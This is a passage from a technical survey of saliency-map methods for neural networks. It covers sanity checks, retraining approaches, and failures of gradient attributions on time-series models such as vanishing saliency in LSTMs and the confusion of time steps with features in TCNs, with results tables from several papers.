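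In practice, RectGrad sets τ separately in each layer so that a fixed percentage q of the units fall at or below it. For photographs of a cabbage butterfly, the maps hardly changed between q = 20 and q = 80. Most activations in a ReLU network are zero, so the threshold is about zero over this range and RectGrad amounts to Guided Backpropagation times the input. Between 80 and 90, the maps showed the butterfly with some flowers or grass, and above 95 they showed mainly the spots on its wings. The network was the same throughout, so whether the maps suggest that it uses the flowers depends on q.

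Kim and colleagues used q = 98 in their comparisons. To test the maps, they replaced the highest-scoring pixels of all CIFAR-10 images with a constant, retrained the network and measured its accuracy, and then did the same with the lowest-scoring pixels. Lower values are better in both columns:

| Method | Removing high-scoring pixels | Removing low-scoring pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.556 | 0.444 |
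| Plain gradient | 0.557 | 0.446 |
| Gradient times input | 0.541 | 0.418 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.552 | 0.393 |
| RectGrad | 0.539 | 0.338 |

RectGrad was clearly the best at finding pixels the network did not need. Its lead in the other test was tiny and, with three networks per setting, could be due to chance. The plain gradient did no better than a random ranking in either test.

Dropping negative contributions also causes a problem when a model cancels noise. In the two-sensor example, where the model computes x₁ − x₂ from a signal of 1 and a disturbance of 5, RectGrad gives scores of 6 and 0, consistent with only the first sensor containing the signal. If the disturbance changes to −5, the output stays the same, but the scores become 0 and 5, so the only nonzero score goes to the sensor with no signal.

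### Maps that survive random weights

An explanation of a trained network should change if the network loses what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random values, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back to the input, and compared the maps at each stage with the original. In a separate test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the labels, with more than 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones.

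Guided Backpropagation maps did not change, however many layers had random weights. Neither did maps from Guided GradCAM, which multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a GradCAM map. After training on shuffled labels, Guided Backpropagation maps did change, but most of a handwritten digit still had positive scores. The plain gradient and GradCAM passed both tests. The plain gradient map, though noisy, therefore depended on what the network had learned, while the much sharper Guided Backpropagation map hardly did.

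Integrated Gradients and gradient times input fell in between. The ranking of their signed scores lost all similarity to the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of a bird remained visible through several more stages of randomization. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, and Adebayo and colleagues showed that multiplying the input by random numbers also produces a picture dominated by the input.

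Network design explains some of the remaining structure. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over a grey image, applies ReLU and sums the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter and on which of the nine surrounding units are on. In a uniform area the units are all in the same state, so the gradient is constant. It changes at edges, so the map traces them even if the filter is random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks. They also found that an ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures strikingly like some saliency maps.

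The test can rule a method out but can't show that it is faithful. The gradient of a linear model with random weights looks like white noise, but it still passes the test because different weights give different noise.

Since RectGrad generalises a method that fails, it is open to the same objection. Kim and colleagues respond to a related one, a proof by Nie, Zhang and Patel that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the image regardless of the network's decision. They argue that the proof doesn't cover RectGrad, because it assumes normal distributions, which a·R doesn't follow, and because RectGrad's threshold differs between layers. They also tested RectGrad on adversarial examples. A method that only redraws the image should give almost the same map for an image and its adversarial copy. RectGrad's maps usually changed a great deal, and where they didn't, the maps of other methods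 hardly changed either.

That is reasonable evidence that RectGrad responds to the predicted class at q = 98. But a proof's conclusion can still be true when the proof no longer applies, and changing the image is a different test from changing the weights. Kim and colleagues didn't test the effect of changing the weights, which would take little effort. The result would probably depend on q, since for q between 20 and 80 RectGrad is nearly the same as the method that failed.

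### Training the network to ignore what the map ignores

In *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021) leave the backward pass alone and train the network so that its ordinary gradient becomes cleaner. For each batch of training data, their procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the output with respect to every input value.
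2. Make a copy of each input in which random values replace the k values with the lowest gradients.
3. Run the network on the original input X and on the masked copy X̃.
4. Update the weights to reduce the combined loss.

The combined loss is

L(f(X), y) + λ·D(f(X) ‖ f(X̃)).

Here L is the usual classification loss for the correct label y. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p·log(p/q) over the classes, where p is a class's probability for the original and q is its probability for the masked copy. D is zero when the two predictions agree. If the network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the original and 0.6 and 0.4 for the masked copy, D is 0.23. The network can reduce D by making its output insensitive to the masked values. λ sets the weight of D, and a value of 1 worked in all the experiments.

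On images, the procedure masked half of the values and barely reduced accuracy. On CIFAR-10, for example, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 91.5%, though training took 155 minutes instead of 47. Storing the masked copies doubled the memory needed. Applying the procedure to a network that has already had ordinary training takes fewer passes through the data. On MNIST, this gave about three quarters of the improvement in a masking test that using the procedure from the start gave.

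Ismail and colleagues trained four kinds of network on their 2020 benchmark of artificial time series with a planted signal: a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which slides filters along the series; an LSTM, which processes the series step by step and keeps a memory; an LSTM with input-cell attention, a variant designed to retain access to earlier inputs; and a Transformer. All four classified nearly every test series correctly. The table gives the precision and recall of the plain gradient map, averaged over ten data sets, minus the value for a random ranking, so a negative number is worse than chance.

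| Network | Precision, ordinary training | Precision, guided training | Recall, ordinary training | Recall, guided training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCN | 0.106 | 0.168 | 0.125 | 0.171 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.060 | 0.118 | 0.075 | 0.136 |
| LSTM | −0.113 | −0.119 | −0.017 | 0.019 |
| Transformer | −0.054 | −0.062 | 0.102 | 0.104 |

Guided training helped the first two networks and did little for the plain gradient in the others. The Transformer mostly got worse with other attribution methods. Of the six methods tested, five lost precision and four lost recall. In a separate experiment, guided training corrected a bias of LSTMs, whose maps tend to miss signals early in the series. The attribution method mattered at least as much as the training. With Integrated Gradients, a TCN trained the ordinary way had a precision 0.233 above chance, which was higher than the plain gradient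 reached after guided training. Adding guided training to Integrated Gradients raised this to 0.291.

The procedure assumes that an input with a low gradient is unimportant, which can be false when the network saturates. In the earlier network f = 3·[1 − ReLU(1 − x₁)] + 0.1·x₂, the gradient at (2, 2) is zero for x₁, although x₁ contributed 3 of the 3.2 units of output. Guided training would mask x₁ first. This would change the prediction and raise the penalty, and to lower it the network would have to stop saturating in x₁ or depend on x₁ less. Either change would make the map agree with the network, but depending on x₁ less would discard a useful input. The classification loss discourages this, except where other inputs carry the same information.

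### Adversarial training and smoothed feature maps

Adversarial training was originally a defence against attacks. At every step, it searches for the small change to each training image that raises the loss most, and trains the network on the altered image. An attack can exploit the derivatives of all the pixels at once, so every non-zero derivative makes the network more vulnerable. Unlike ordinary training, adversarial training therefore pushes derivatives towards zero unless they improve the classification enough to outweigh the added vulnerability.

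In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, published in March 2026, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) combine this with smoothing inside the network. After the first block of layers they insert a step that blurs each feature map A, mixes the blurred maps with learned weights, and adds the result to the original:

A_new = A + Mix(Blur(A)).

The blur is part of the network during and after training. It is meant to suppress rapid variation between neighbouring activations, which would otherwise feed into the gradient. The motivation is a bound for a one-layer model H(w·x), whose gradient changes between two inputs by at most max|H″|·‖w‖² times the distance between them. Under this bound, low curvature means stable maps, but there is no guarantee for ReLU because its slope jumps at zero.

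These are the results for plain gradient maps. "Instability" is the change in the map relative to the change in the network's output, and the masking test measures the loss of accuracy.

| Measure | Data | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| | Imagenette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Sparseness (higher is better) | CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
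| | Imagenette | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Instability (lower is better) | CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| | Imagenette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| Masking test (higher is better) | CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| | Imagenette | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training made the CIFAR-10 maps much sparser but also less stable by this measure. Smoothing restored some of the stability, but the ordinary network remained the most stable on both data sets. When Bhusal and colleagues added random noise to the images and compared the maps directly, the order reversed, and the smoothed networks had the most stable maps. This may be because the first measure divides by the change in the network's output, which is so small in a robust network that even a small change in its map counts as large.

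They also showed maps for 20 images to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, without telling them which network produced each map. The students rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the map gave enough information to understand the decision. The average was 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. Trust in the classification averaged 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. The images came from CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, where the smoothed networks make about twice as many errors as the ordinary ones, so the clearer maps led the students to put more trust in the less accurate networks.

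### A clean map of a different model

Retraining replaces the model to be explained. A bank that has to account for a loan decision can't use the map of a network it trained afterwards, even if the two networks agree on that case. The new network may have used different inputs to reach the same answer, as Woerl and colleagues' results for 30 networks with nearly equal accuracy suggest. Retraining makes sense only for someone willing to use the new model and accept its errors. On Imagenette, adversarial training combined with smoothing raises the error rate from 3.7% to 33.4%. Saliency-guided training reduces accuracy much less.

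Retraining also makes it harder to tell whether the maps have improved. A masking test normally compares two maps of the same network, but after retraining it compares two networks, each with its own map. If the new network's accuracy falls faster when the highest-scoring pixels are removed, its map may be better at finding the pixels that matter, or the network may depend on fewer pixels and break more easily. Ismail and colleagues' results on MNIST and Bhusal and colleagues' masking test could have either explanation. Subtracting the accuracy each network loses when randomly chosen pixels are removed would help to separate the two, much as the time-series benchmark subtracts the value for a random ranking.

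## Time-series models: saliency that confuses time steps with features

Most of the evidence so far comes from photographs, where both axes of the saliency map are positions in space. The map of a multivariate series has one axis for time and one for variables, and it can be accurate on one axis and wrong on the other. Ismail (2022), in *Interpretable Deep Learning for Time Series*, distinguishes two failures. In recurrent networks, which process a series one step at a time, the saliency scores of early inputs vanish. In temporal convolutional networks (TCNs) and Transformers, the map tends to highlight the right time steps but can't distinguish between the variables within them.

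### How early inputs vanish

A recurrent network carries a hidden state h from each time step to the next. At step t it combines the previous state with the new input x_t, and after the last step T it computes the class score from h_T. An early input affects the score only through all the later states, so its gradient is a product:

∂S_c/∂x_t = ∂S_c/∂h_T · (∂h_T/∂h_{T−1}) · … · (∂h_{t+1}/∂h_t) · ∂h_t/∂x_t.

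In a series of 50 steps, 49 factors link the first hidden state to the last. If each is 0.9, their product is 0.0057, so only about 0.6% of the gradient remains. Readers compare the scores in a saliency map with one another, so early inputs look unimportant next to later ones. Suppose the last input is pure noise, and the first input affects the hidden state at its own step ten times as strongly as the noise does at the last step. The noise still scores about 17 times as high as the first input.

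The LSTM's design is meant to limit this decay. It keeps a separate memory c and updates it by

c_t = f_t·c_{t−1} + i_t·c̃_t, h_t = o_t·tanh(c_t).

The forget gate f_t sets how much of the old memory stays, i_t sets how much of the new content c̃_t enters, and o_t sets how much of the memory the network reads out. All three lie between 0 and 1. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, drop the terms that contain weight matrices, which they expect to vanish over many steps, and arrive at

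∂h_t/∂h_{t−1} ≈ o_t·(1 − tanh²(c_t))·f_t.

None of these factors exceeds 1, so the product shrinks with every step. But the formula exaggerates the decay, because the memory passes from step to step through the forget gate alone, and the other two factors apply only where the network reads the memory out. With a forget gate of 0.99, 61% of the gradient along this route would remain after 49 steps. How fast the scores vanish therefore depends on what the LSTM has learned.

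A vanished score can also be correct. If the forget gate shrinks the memory by a tenth at every step, the trace of an early input shrinks as fast as its gradient, and the network really has almost forgotten it. The map misleads when the memory stays intact and the gradient vanishes anyway. A simple recurrent unit can do this:

h_t = tanh(3·h_{t−1} + x_t).

If the state starts at zero and every input after the first is zero, the first input alone decides the output. The state settles at 0.995 when x₁ is 1 and at −0.995 when x₁ is −1. But once the state has settled, each step multiplies the derivative by about 0.03, so by step 50 the score of x₁ is practically zero. This is saturation again, building up over time. In principle, Integrated Gradients would credit x₁ with the full 0.995, but the output rises within such a tiny part of the path that evenly spaced points would miss it.

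### What the LSTMs had used

Ismail and colleagues tested for vanishing saliency on artificial series with 100 variables and 100 time steps. Each series was random noise with a block of signal planted in it, as in their later benchmark. The block lay in roughly the first 30 steps, the middle 40 or the last 30. The overlap in the table is the weighted Jaccard similarity between the saliency map and the absolute input values, where 1 is a perfect match.

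| Network | Early block: accuracy | Early block: overlap | Middle block: accuracy | Middle block: overlap | Late block: accuracy | Late block: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53.4% | 0.000 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.019 |
| LSTM with self-attention | 100% | 0.048 | 100% | 0.048 | 100% | 0.045 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 100% | 0.103 | 100% | 0.124 | 100% | 0.110 |

The result for the early block is weak evidence about the map. The plain LSTM was barely better than guessing, so a map without early scores may describe it correctly. The middle block is better evidence, because the LSTM classified 98.6% of the series correctly and must have used the block to do so. Even here, the measure depends on the size of the scores as well as their position, so a map with tiny scores in the right places would also give a value near zero.

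A test on brain scans avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking of the scores. The scans recorded activity in many brain regions while people performed a task and then rested, and the network had to identify the task. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, so that period contained no usable signal. Yet when the LSTM's inputs were ranked by score, more than 70% of the top tenth came from the rest period.

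Ismail and colleagues then removed the inputs that scored highest on the plain LSTM's own gradient map, which lowered its accuracy by 2%. Its accuracy fell by 6% when they instead removed the inputs that scored highest on the map of a second network, an LSTM with input-cell attention. The plain LSTM therefore relied on inputs that its own map had missed, which is the most direct evidence that vanishing saliency misrepresents the model.

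### Input-cell attention

Input-cell attention shortens the chain of factors. At each step, this variant replaces the current input to the LSTM cell with weighted sums of all the inputs so far, including the current one. If X_t is the table of inputs up to time t, with one row per time step, the cell receives

M_t = A_t·X_t, A_t = softmax(W₂·tanh(W₁·X_tᵀ)).

Each row of A_t contains one weight per time step, and the weights in a row add up to 1. The network learns W₁ and W₂ along with its other parameters. In the experiments, Ismail and colleagues averaged the rows of M_t, so the cell received a single vector of the usual length.

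The last cell then has a direct link to the first input. If it spreads its attention evenly over 50 steps, each step has a weight of 2%, however early it comes. Adding attention to the last ten steps alone was not enough, because the scores in the middle block still vanished eventually, though they lasted longer than in a plain LSTM. Standard self-attention, which combines the hidden states of all the steps, also gives the output a short route to early steps, but its maps had less than half the overlap in the table.

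The improvement is still modest in absolute terms. Ismail and colleagues also measured the distance between each map and the correct one, on a scale where an empty map scores 1 and a perfect map scores 0. For the middle block, the plain LSTM scored 1.003 and the LSTM with input-cell attention scored 0.891. When the position of the block varied between series, the variant classified only 77.6% of the series correctly, compared with 100% for self-attention. Because the variant is a different network, it can't explain an LSTM already in use.

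### The 2020 benchmark

Ismail and colleagues extended the artificial data in 2020 into a benchmark that also covers networks without recurrence. The background of each 50 × 50 series comes from one of seven processes:

- independent Gaussian noise
- an autoregressive process, in which each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus noise
- a continuous version of the autoregressive process
- a non-linear autoregressive moving average
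- a sine wave with noise
- a wave whose height and frequency vary
- a mixture of Gaussian processes

They combined these with ten ways of placing the signal, which gave 70 data sets. In the "Middle Box" layout, the signal fills a fixed block that covers more than 35% of the cells, and in "Moving Box" the block changes position from series to series. Other layouts use small blocks of less than 10% of the cells, or rare signals in less than 5%. In two layouts, the class depends only on where the signal lies, not on its value.

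The benchmark compares an LSTM, an LSTM with input-cell attention, a TCN and a Transformer, and reports results only for models with accuracy above 95%. It applies ten attribution methods to these models, six based on gradients and four based on changing the inputs, along with a random ranking.

To evaluate a saliency map, Ismail and colleagues mask the highest-scoring cells until they account for a chosen share of the map's total score, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. They use shares of the total score rather than numbers of cells because scores fall roughly exponentially with rank. They replace each masked cell with a new value from the background process. This keeps the input closer to the training data than setting cells to zero would, although the training data never contain a half-erased block. They compute precision and recall, weighted by the scores, at each step and then calculate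 the area under the resulting curves.

Most combinations of network and saliency method failed. The maps were much better at identifying important time steps than important variables. In an informative time step, they marked nearly every variable as important, so recall over variables was very high and precision was very low. For the LSTM, masking the top-scoring cells lowered accuracy about as fast as masking random cells, with every method. The choice of network affected precision and recall more than the choice of method, and no method was best in every case.

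These are the results for the TCN. DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT scores over several reference inputs, and the last row uses a correction that Ismail and colleagues propose.

| Map | Middle Box: precision and recall (higher is better) | Middle Box: accuracy under masking (lower is better) | Moving Box: precision and recall (higher is better) | Moving Box: accuracy under masking (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
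| Gradient | 0.331 | 64.90 | 0.225 | 95.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.294 | 64.00 | 0.241 | 92.90 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 68.30 | 0.288 | 94.05 |
| Rescaled gradient | 0.399 | 62.20 | 0.335 | 84.00 |

SmoothGrad did worse than the plain gradient on Middle Box and slightly better on Moving Box, so averaging over noisy copies did not reliably help. The two measures also ranked methods differently. On Middle Box, DeepSHAP marked the signal better than the gradient did, but masking its top cells reduced the network's accuracy less. Ismail and colleagues found more broadly that the methods with the steepest fall in accuracy often had the lowest precision and recall, so relying on a masking test alone can lead to choosing the wrong map.

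### Why whole time steps score high

When Ismail and colleagues gave the same series to an image network, its saliency maps picked out the informative cells. A TCN also produced readable maps when they laid out a handwritten digit as a single variable with 784 time steps. When they split the digit into two variables of 392 steps each, the maps were already harder to read. The researchers concluded that the maps fail when time and features are both present, and called the mathematical mechanism "an open question".

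Part of the answer may lie in the first layer. An ordinary TCN slides its filters along time only, so each first-layer unit has a weight for every variable. Take a single unit that reads one time step at a time and computes w·x_t. If δ_t is the gradient that reaches this unit at time t, the map is

R_{i,t} = w_i·δ_t.

The profile over time can be accurate, but the profile over variables is the same at every step. Suppose variable 1 carries the signal in the first half of the series and variable 2 carries it in the second half. A unit with weights (1, 1) detects both signals, but its map marks both variables throughout the series. A real network adds up many such products and can do better, but each active unit still contributes its weights for all the variables, including leftover weights on variables that contain only noise. An image network's small filters slide along both axes, so a unit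 that responds to the block has no weights for distant variables.

This explanation fits the comparison with the image network and the finding that saliency-guided training, which discourages sensitivity to low-gradient inputs, improved the TCN's precision. It remains untested, but one could test it by giving each variable its own first-layer filters and checking whether the saliency maps confuse time steps with features less.

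If the explanation is right, the map correctly highlights noise variables, because a TCN that has leftover weights on those variables does respond to them. This would also explain why methods that change the inputs did no better than gradients. The benchmark records where the signal is, but not which cells the network uses.

The autoregressive series widen this gap because the value just before the block is a distractor, like the second sensor in the brain-recording example. In the simple autoregressive process, the background has a variance of about 5.3. Subtracting 0.9 times the previous value reduces the variance to 1 and leaves the signal in the first cell of the block intact. A network that learned this subtraction would use the cell before the block, and an accurate gradient map would mark that cell, which the benchmark would count as an error.

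### Temporal saliency rescaling

Since the maps locate time steps better than variables, Ismail and colleagues score the two separately and multiply the results. Their method, temporal saliency rescaling, works on top of any attribution method:

1. Compute the ordinary map R(X).
2. For each time step t, set all variables at t to zero, compute the map again, and add up the absolute changes over all cells. The sum is the time score of t.
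3. Skip the time steps whose time score is below a threshold. At each remaining step, set one variable at a time to zero, compute the map again, and add up the changes in the same way. The sum is the feature score.
4. Multiply the time score by the feature score to get the final score of the cell.

For a TCN with the plain gradient, this raised the area under precision and recall from 0.331 to 0.399 on Middle Box and from 0.225 to 0.335 on Moving Box. The maps of other methods also improved visibly, except those of SmoothGrad and Gradient SHAP, which both add random noise to the input. Ismail and colleagues suggest that a noisy map makes a poor baseline. Two SmoothGrad maps of the same series differ even when nothing is masked, and the masking method adds up those differences over 2,500 cells. Using the same noise patterns for both maps should remove much of this error.

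The method needs about T + T·(1 − α)·N maps, where α is the share of time steps it skips. For 50 time steps (T) and 50 variables (N), that is 2,550 maps with no skipping and 300 with α = 0.9. Masking variables in groups of G divides the second term by G.

A version that masks each variable over the whole series needs only T + N = 100 maps, but it brings back the problem of fixed profiles. If variable A matters early and variable B matters late, both variables and both periods receive high scores, so the products of those scores are high for all four combinations.

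When the underlying map is the plain gradient, rescaling measures how much masking changes the gradient, whereas a perturbation method measures how much masking changes the output. A linear model has the same gradient for every input, so masking leaves the gradient unchanged and the rescaled map is blank, however large the weights are. In a ReLU network, the scores depend on how much the gradient changes when masking moves the input from one linear region to another. In the benchmark, rescaling helped find the planted signal in a TCN, but that doesn't show it would work for a forecasting model that is close to linear.

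### Independent noise in a correlated series

SmoothGrad adds independent noise to every value, so it is poorly suited to many time series, where neighbouring values are similar. In an autoregressive series with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours, the typical change from one step to the next is 0.45. If the values run from about −2.5 to 2.5, noise at 15% of the range has a standard deviation of 0.75 and raises the typical change to 1.15. The noisy copies are about 2.6 times as jagged as the real series, so SmoothGrad averages gradients at inputs unlike those in the training data.

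This noise does not cancel in a model that responds to changes between neighbouring steps. In a model that uses the average level over 50 steps, most of it cancels, leaving a standard deviation of only 0.11. A single noise level can therefore be far too high for one pattern and too low for another in the same series.

Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Get Me Wrong*, compared nine attribution methods on time series and found that SmoothGrad's maps had low average robustness, meaning that small changes to the input changed the maps considerably. The maps also differed a lot between series of the same class. On images, however, Bykov and colleagues had found SmoothGrad more stable than the plain gradient. Löffler and colleagues suspect that the added noise compounds. Sampling error may also contribute, since SmoothGrad draws new noise for each map. Löffler and colleagues excluded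 LSTMs from the comparison after preliminary tests produced noisy or vanishing saliency, so their results provide little evidence about recurrent classifiers.

### When noise moves the map

Averaging also assumes that noise changes the scores' values but not their positions. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues, April 2026) describes a case where noise moves the scores instead. The paper studies a network that forecasts the weather over France one hour ahead, on a grid with points about 2.5 km apart. The researchers explained the network's rain forecast for Paris using its gradient with respect to the west–east wind at high altitude.

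Moderate noise in the wind field increased the forecast error by less than 1% but shifted the saliency map's centre of mass by 10–15 km on average, or four to six grid points. The shift reached about 115 km for a forecast five hours ahead, which the network makes by running five times and feeding each output into the next run. Essafouri and colleagues attribute these shifts to the network's design. Max-pooling, for example, sends the gradient back only to the largest value in a small area, so a little noise can move the whole gradient to a neighbouring point.

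Averaging such maps blurs them. If three noisy copies each produce a single peak, at positions 10, 11 and 12, SmoothGrad returns three peaks of a third of the height. WassersteinGrad returns one peak near position 11. It takes absolute values and divides each map by its total, so that the scores form a distribution μᵢ over the grid. It then looks for the distribution μ that minimises

W₂²(μ, μ₁) + W₂²(μ, μ₂) + … + W₂²(μ, μₙ).

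W₂² measures how far score must move to turn one distribution into another, with each unit of score weighted by the square of the distance it travels. The distribution with the smallest average W₂² to a set of distributions is called their Wasserstein barycentre. Essafouri and colleagues compute a faster approximation that slightly blurs the barycentre, and their method takes about twice as long as SmoothGrad.

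The evidence that noise moves the map is stronger than the evidence that WassersteinGrad explains the model better. In a masking test on 100 episodes of heavy rain, WassersteinGrad scored 0.762 for forecasts five hours ahead, compared with 0.757 for SmoothGrad. The standard errors are 0.016 and 0.017, so the difference may be chance. In one-hour forecasts, the direction of WassersteinGrad's map changed about 21 times less than that of SmoothGrad's map under small perturbations. But WassersteinGrad's barycentre is a broad map without signs, and broad maps change less anyway.

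Applying the method to ordinary time series would take some care. The weather example has correlations across space, where the distance between two points has a clear meaning. Time steps also have distances between them, but variables such as blood pressure and heart rate usually don't, so one would have to transport scores along each variable separately. Essafouri and colleagues call independent noise "physically uninformed" and suggest replacing it with more realistic disturbances, but leave this to later work.

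### The same series at another position

Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, tested whether a saliency map stays the same when the series only shifts in time. They used five real data sets with one variable each, including heart and power-demand recordings. They placed each series in a longer grid of four variables, filled the remaining cells with noise, and made three versions, with the series early, in the middle or late. They trained the networks on all three versions.

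For each pair of copies, they compared how the map ranked the values of the real series. The measure is Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. These are the averages for Integrated Gradients on four of the data sets:

| Data set | LSTM | TCN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power demand | 0.852 | 0.060 | 0.026 |
| Wine | 0.918 | 0.052 | 0.107 |
| Heart recordings | 0.954 | 0.129 | 0.315 |
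| Mote strain (sensor readings) | 0.950 | 0.055 | 0.291 |

Balestra and colleagues found that the LSTM's saliency maps agree because they favour the last time steps wherever the series lies. The order of the scores therefore hardly depends on the content. This makes the rankings match, so the LSTM looks excellent even though its maps are poor.

Maps for the other networks can still locate the relevant part of the series despite their low values. Feature ablation, a perturbation method, recovered 78% to 83% of the relevant cells for the Transformer on the heart recordings, although the ranking within those cells had a τ of only 0.02 between copies. Neighbouring values in a recording carry much the same information, so the network may use different ones at different positions, or the method may rank near-equal values arbitrarily. Either way, a reader can trust the marked region more than the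 exact peak.

In another test they swapped the real variable with a noise variable and checked whether the scores moved with it. For Integrated Gradients on the heart recordings, τ was 0.207 for the TCN and 0.415 for the Transformer. However, they trained separate networks for the two arrangements. Networks that differ only in their random training steps can have very different maps, so this test can't isolate the effect of the swap. Neither test included the plain gradient or SmoothGrad.

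### Newer forecasting models

The 2020 benchmark covers classifiers, and its networks predate the Transformer designs now common in forecasting. *Learning Temporal Saliency for Time Series Forecasting with Cross-Scale Attention* (2025) checks three newer forecasters, PatchTST, iTransformer and TimeMixer. On artificial data, PatchTST's attention weights roughly matched the time steps that mattered, but iTransformer's did not. TimeMixer had difficulty identifying the right variables, as measured by feature ablation and Integrated Gradients. The check is only partial, because the paper proposes a competing model and rates the Transformers' time steps by attention weights instead of gradients.

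The result for iTransformer follows from its design, which turns each variable's whole history into one input. Its attention weights connect variables to variables, so they contain no information about time steps. Its gradient map could have the reverse of the TCN's problem. The first layer has a weight for every time step of a variable, so the map might highlight the right variable but mark nearly all of its history. Running the 2020 benchmark on iTransformer and PatchTST, which processes short stretches of each variable separately, would test this prediction and the first-layer explanation for the TCN.

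## Time-series models: patterns that scores for single time steps cannot show

A model can respond to a property of the whole series, such as a rhythm or a trend, that no single score in a saliency map can show. The map may then look scattered even though every score in it is correct. On this view, part of the apparent noise comes from giving each time step its own score, and a better gradient won't remove it.

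### A rhythm in a map of time steps

Suppose a model measures the power of a series at one frequency. It multiplies the series by a cosine and by a sine of that frequency, adds up the products, and squares the two sums:

C = Σ x_t·cos(ωt), S = Σ x_t·sin(ωt), f = C² + S².

The gradient at step t is

∂f/∂x_t = 2C·cos(ωt) + 2S·sin(ωt).

If the series is the cosine itself, 50 steps long with ten steps per cycle, then C is 25, S is 0 and the output is 625. The gradient at step t is 50·cos(ωt), so the scores swing between 50 and −50, with magnitudes of about 15 next to each zero crossing. If the cosine starts a quarter of a cycle later, the output is still 625, but the scores with the largest magnitudes move to where the smallest were.

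Each of these scores is correct, because changing one value near a zero crossing has little effect on the output. But a reader could wrongly conclude that the model depends on particular time steps, when it responds to the rhythm wherever the peaks fall. A map over frequencies would instead have a single peak, at the frequency of that rhythm.

The usual remedies don't help here. This model's gradient is linear in the series, so the noise that SmoothGrad adds averages out and leaves 50·cos(ωt) unchanged. Integrated Gradients with an all-zero reference gives 25·cos²(ωt), which is also close to zero near the zero crossings. Retraining can't help either, because every model that computes this power has the same gradient.

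The example supports the argument less than it appears to, because a careful reader could get the frequency from the signed gradient map. The map is a clean cosine and would stay one even if the series also contained a lot of noise. It becomes much harder to read if the model uses several frequencies at once, or if the method multiplies the gradient by a noisy input.

### Adding a Fourier layer

In *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023) score the frequencies in a time series without retraining the model. They put two linear layers in front of it. The first applies the Fourier transform, which rewrites the series as a sum of waves, one for each frequency. The second converts the waves back into the series. The model's output stays the same, but an attribution method can now score the waves between the two layers.

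For many methods, the frequency scores follow directly from the time-step scores. If w_{k,n} is the value of wave k at step n, the waves at that step add up to x_n, and frequency k receives

R_k = Σ_n (w_{k,n}/x_n)·R_n.

Suppose a value of 2 is the sum of 3 from one wave and −1 from another, and has a score of 4. The first wave then receives a score of 6 and the second −2, so the total stays at 4. The cosine example has only one wave, which receives the whole 625 from Integrated Gradients.

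Vielhaben and colleagues mainly use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network and divides each unit's share among the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions. They tested it on artificial series of 2,560 steps whose class depended on which of four frequencies were present, using a network that classified 99.9% of the test series correctly. In the time domain, the LRP scores were spread fairly evenly across the series. In the frequency domain, 94% of the positive score fell on the informative frequencies, and Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did equally well.

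In the frequency domain, the plain gradient put only 51% of its positive score on the right frequencies, even though the task was ideal for a frequency map. Vielhaben and colleagues explain that the gradient ignores how strong each frequency is in the series, so a frequency that is barely present can still score high.

A test on recordings of spoken digits gave a similar result. Starting from an empty signal, Vielhaben and colleagues added time steps or frequencies in order of their scores and measured how quickly the network's probability for the correct digit rose. Higher values are better:

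| Method | Scores for time steps | Scores for frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Plain gradient | 0.51 | 0.36 |

Scoring frequencies instead of time steps helped Integrated Gradients and gradient times input but made the plain gradient worse. Vielhaben and colleagues warn against comparing the two columns too closely, because a partly built signal is unrealistic in different ways in the time and frequency domains. Still, the table gives no evidence that the plain gradient did poorly only because it scored time steps.

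Two of their other cases show more clearly what a map over time can fail to show. They added low-pitched noise to every recording of the digit zero and trained a network on the result. The network learned this shortcut and classified 98% of recordings with added noise as zero, regardless of the digit. In the time domain, the only sign of this was some relevance in the silence before and after the word. In the frequency domain, the relevance was concentrated below 50 Hz, where the noise was.

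The other case is a network that classifies heartbeats in an electrocardiogram (ECG). For 44.3% of the test beats, the highest frequency score was at frequency zero, which represents the average level of the recording. Every time step contributes equally to an average, so there is no obvious way to single it out in a map over time. The time map of a normal beat suggested instead that the network used the beat's sharp spike, as a cardiologist would.

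### When the two maps disagree

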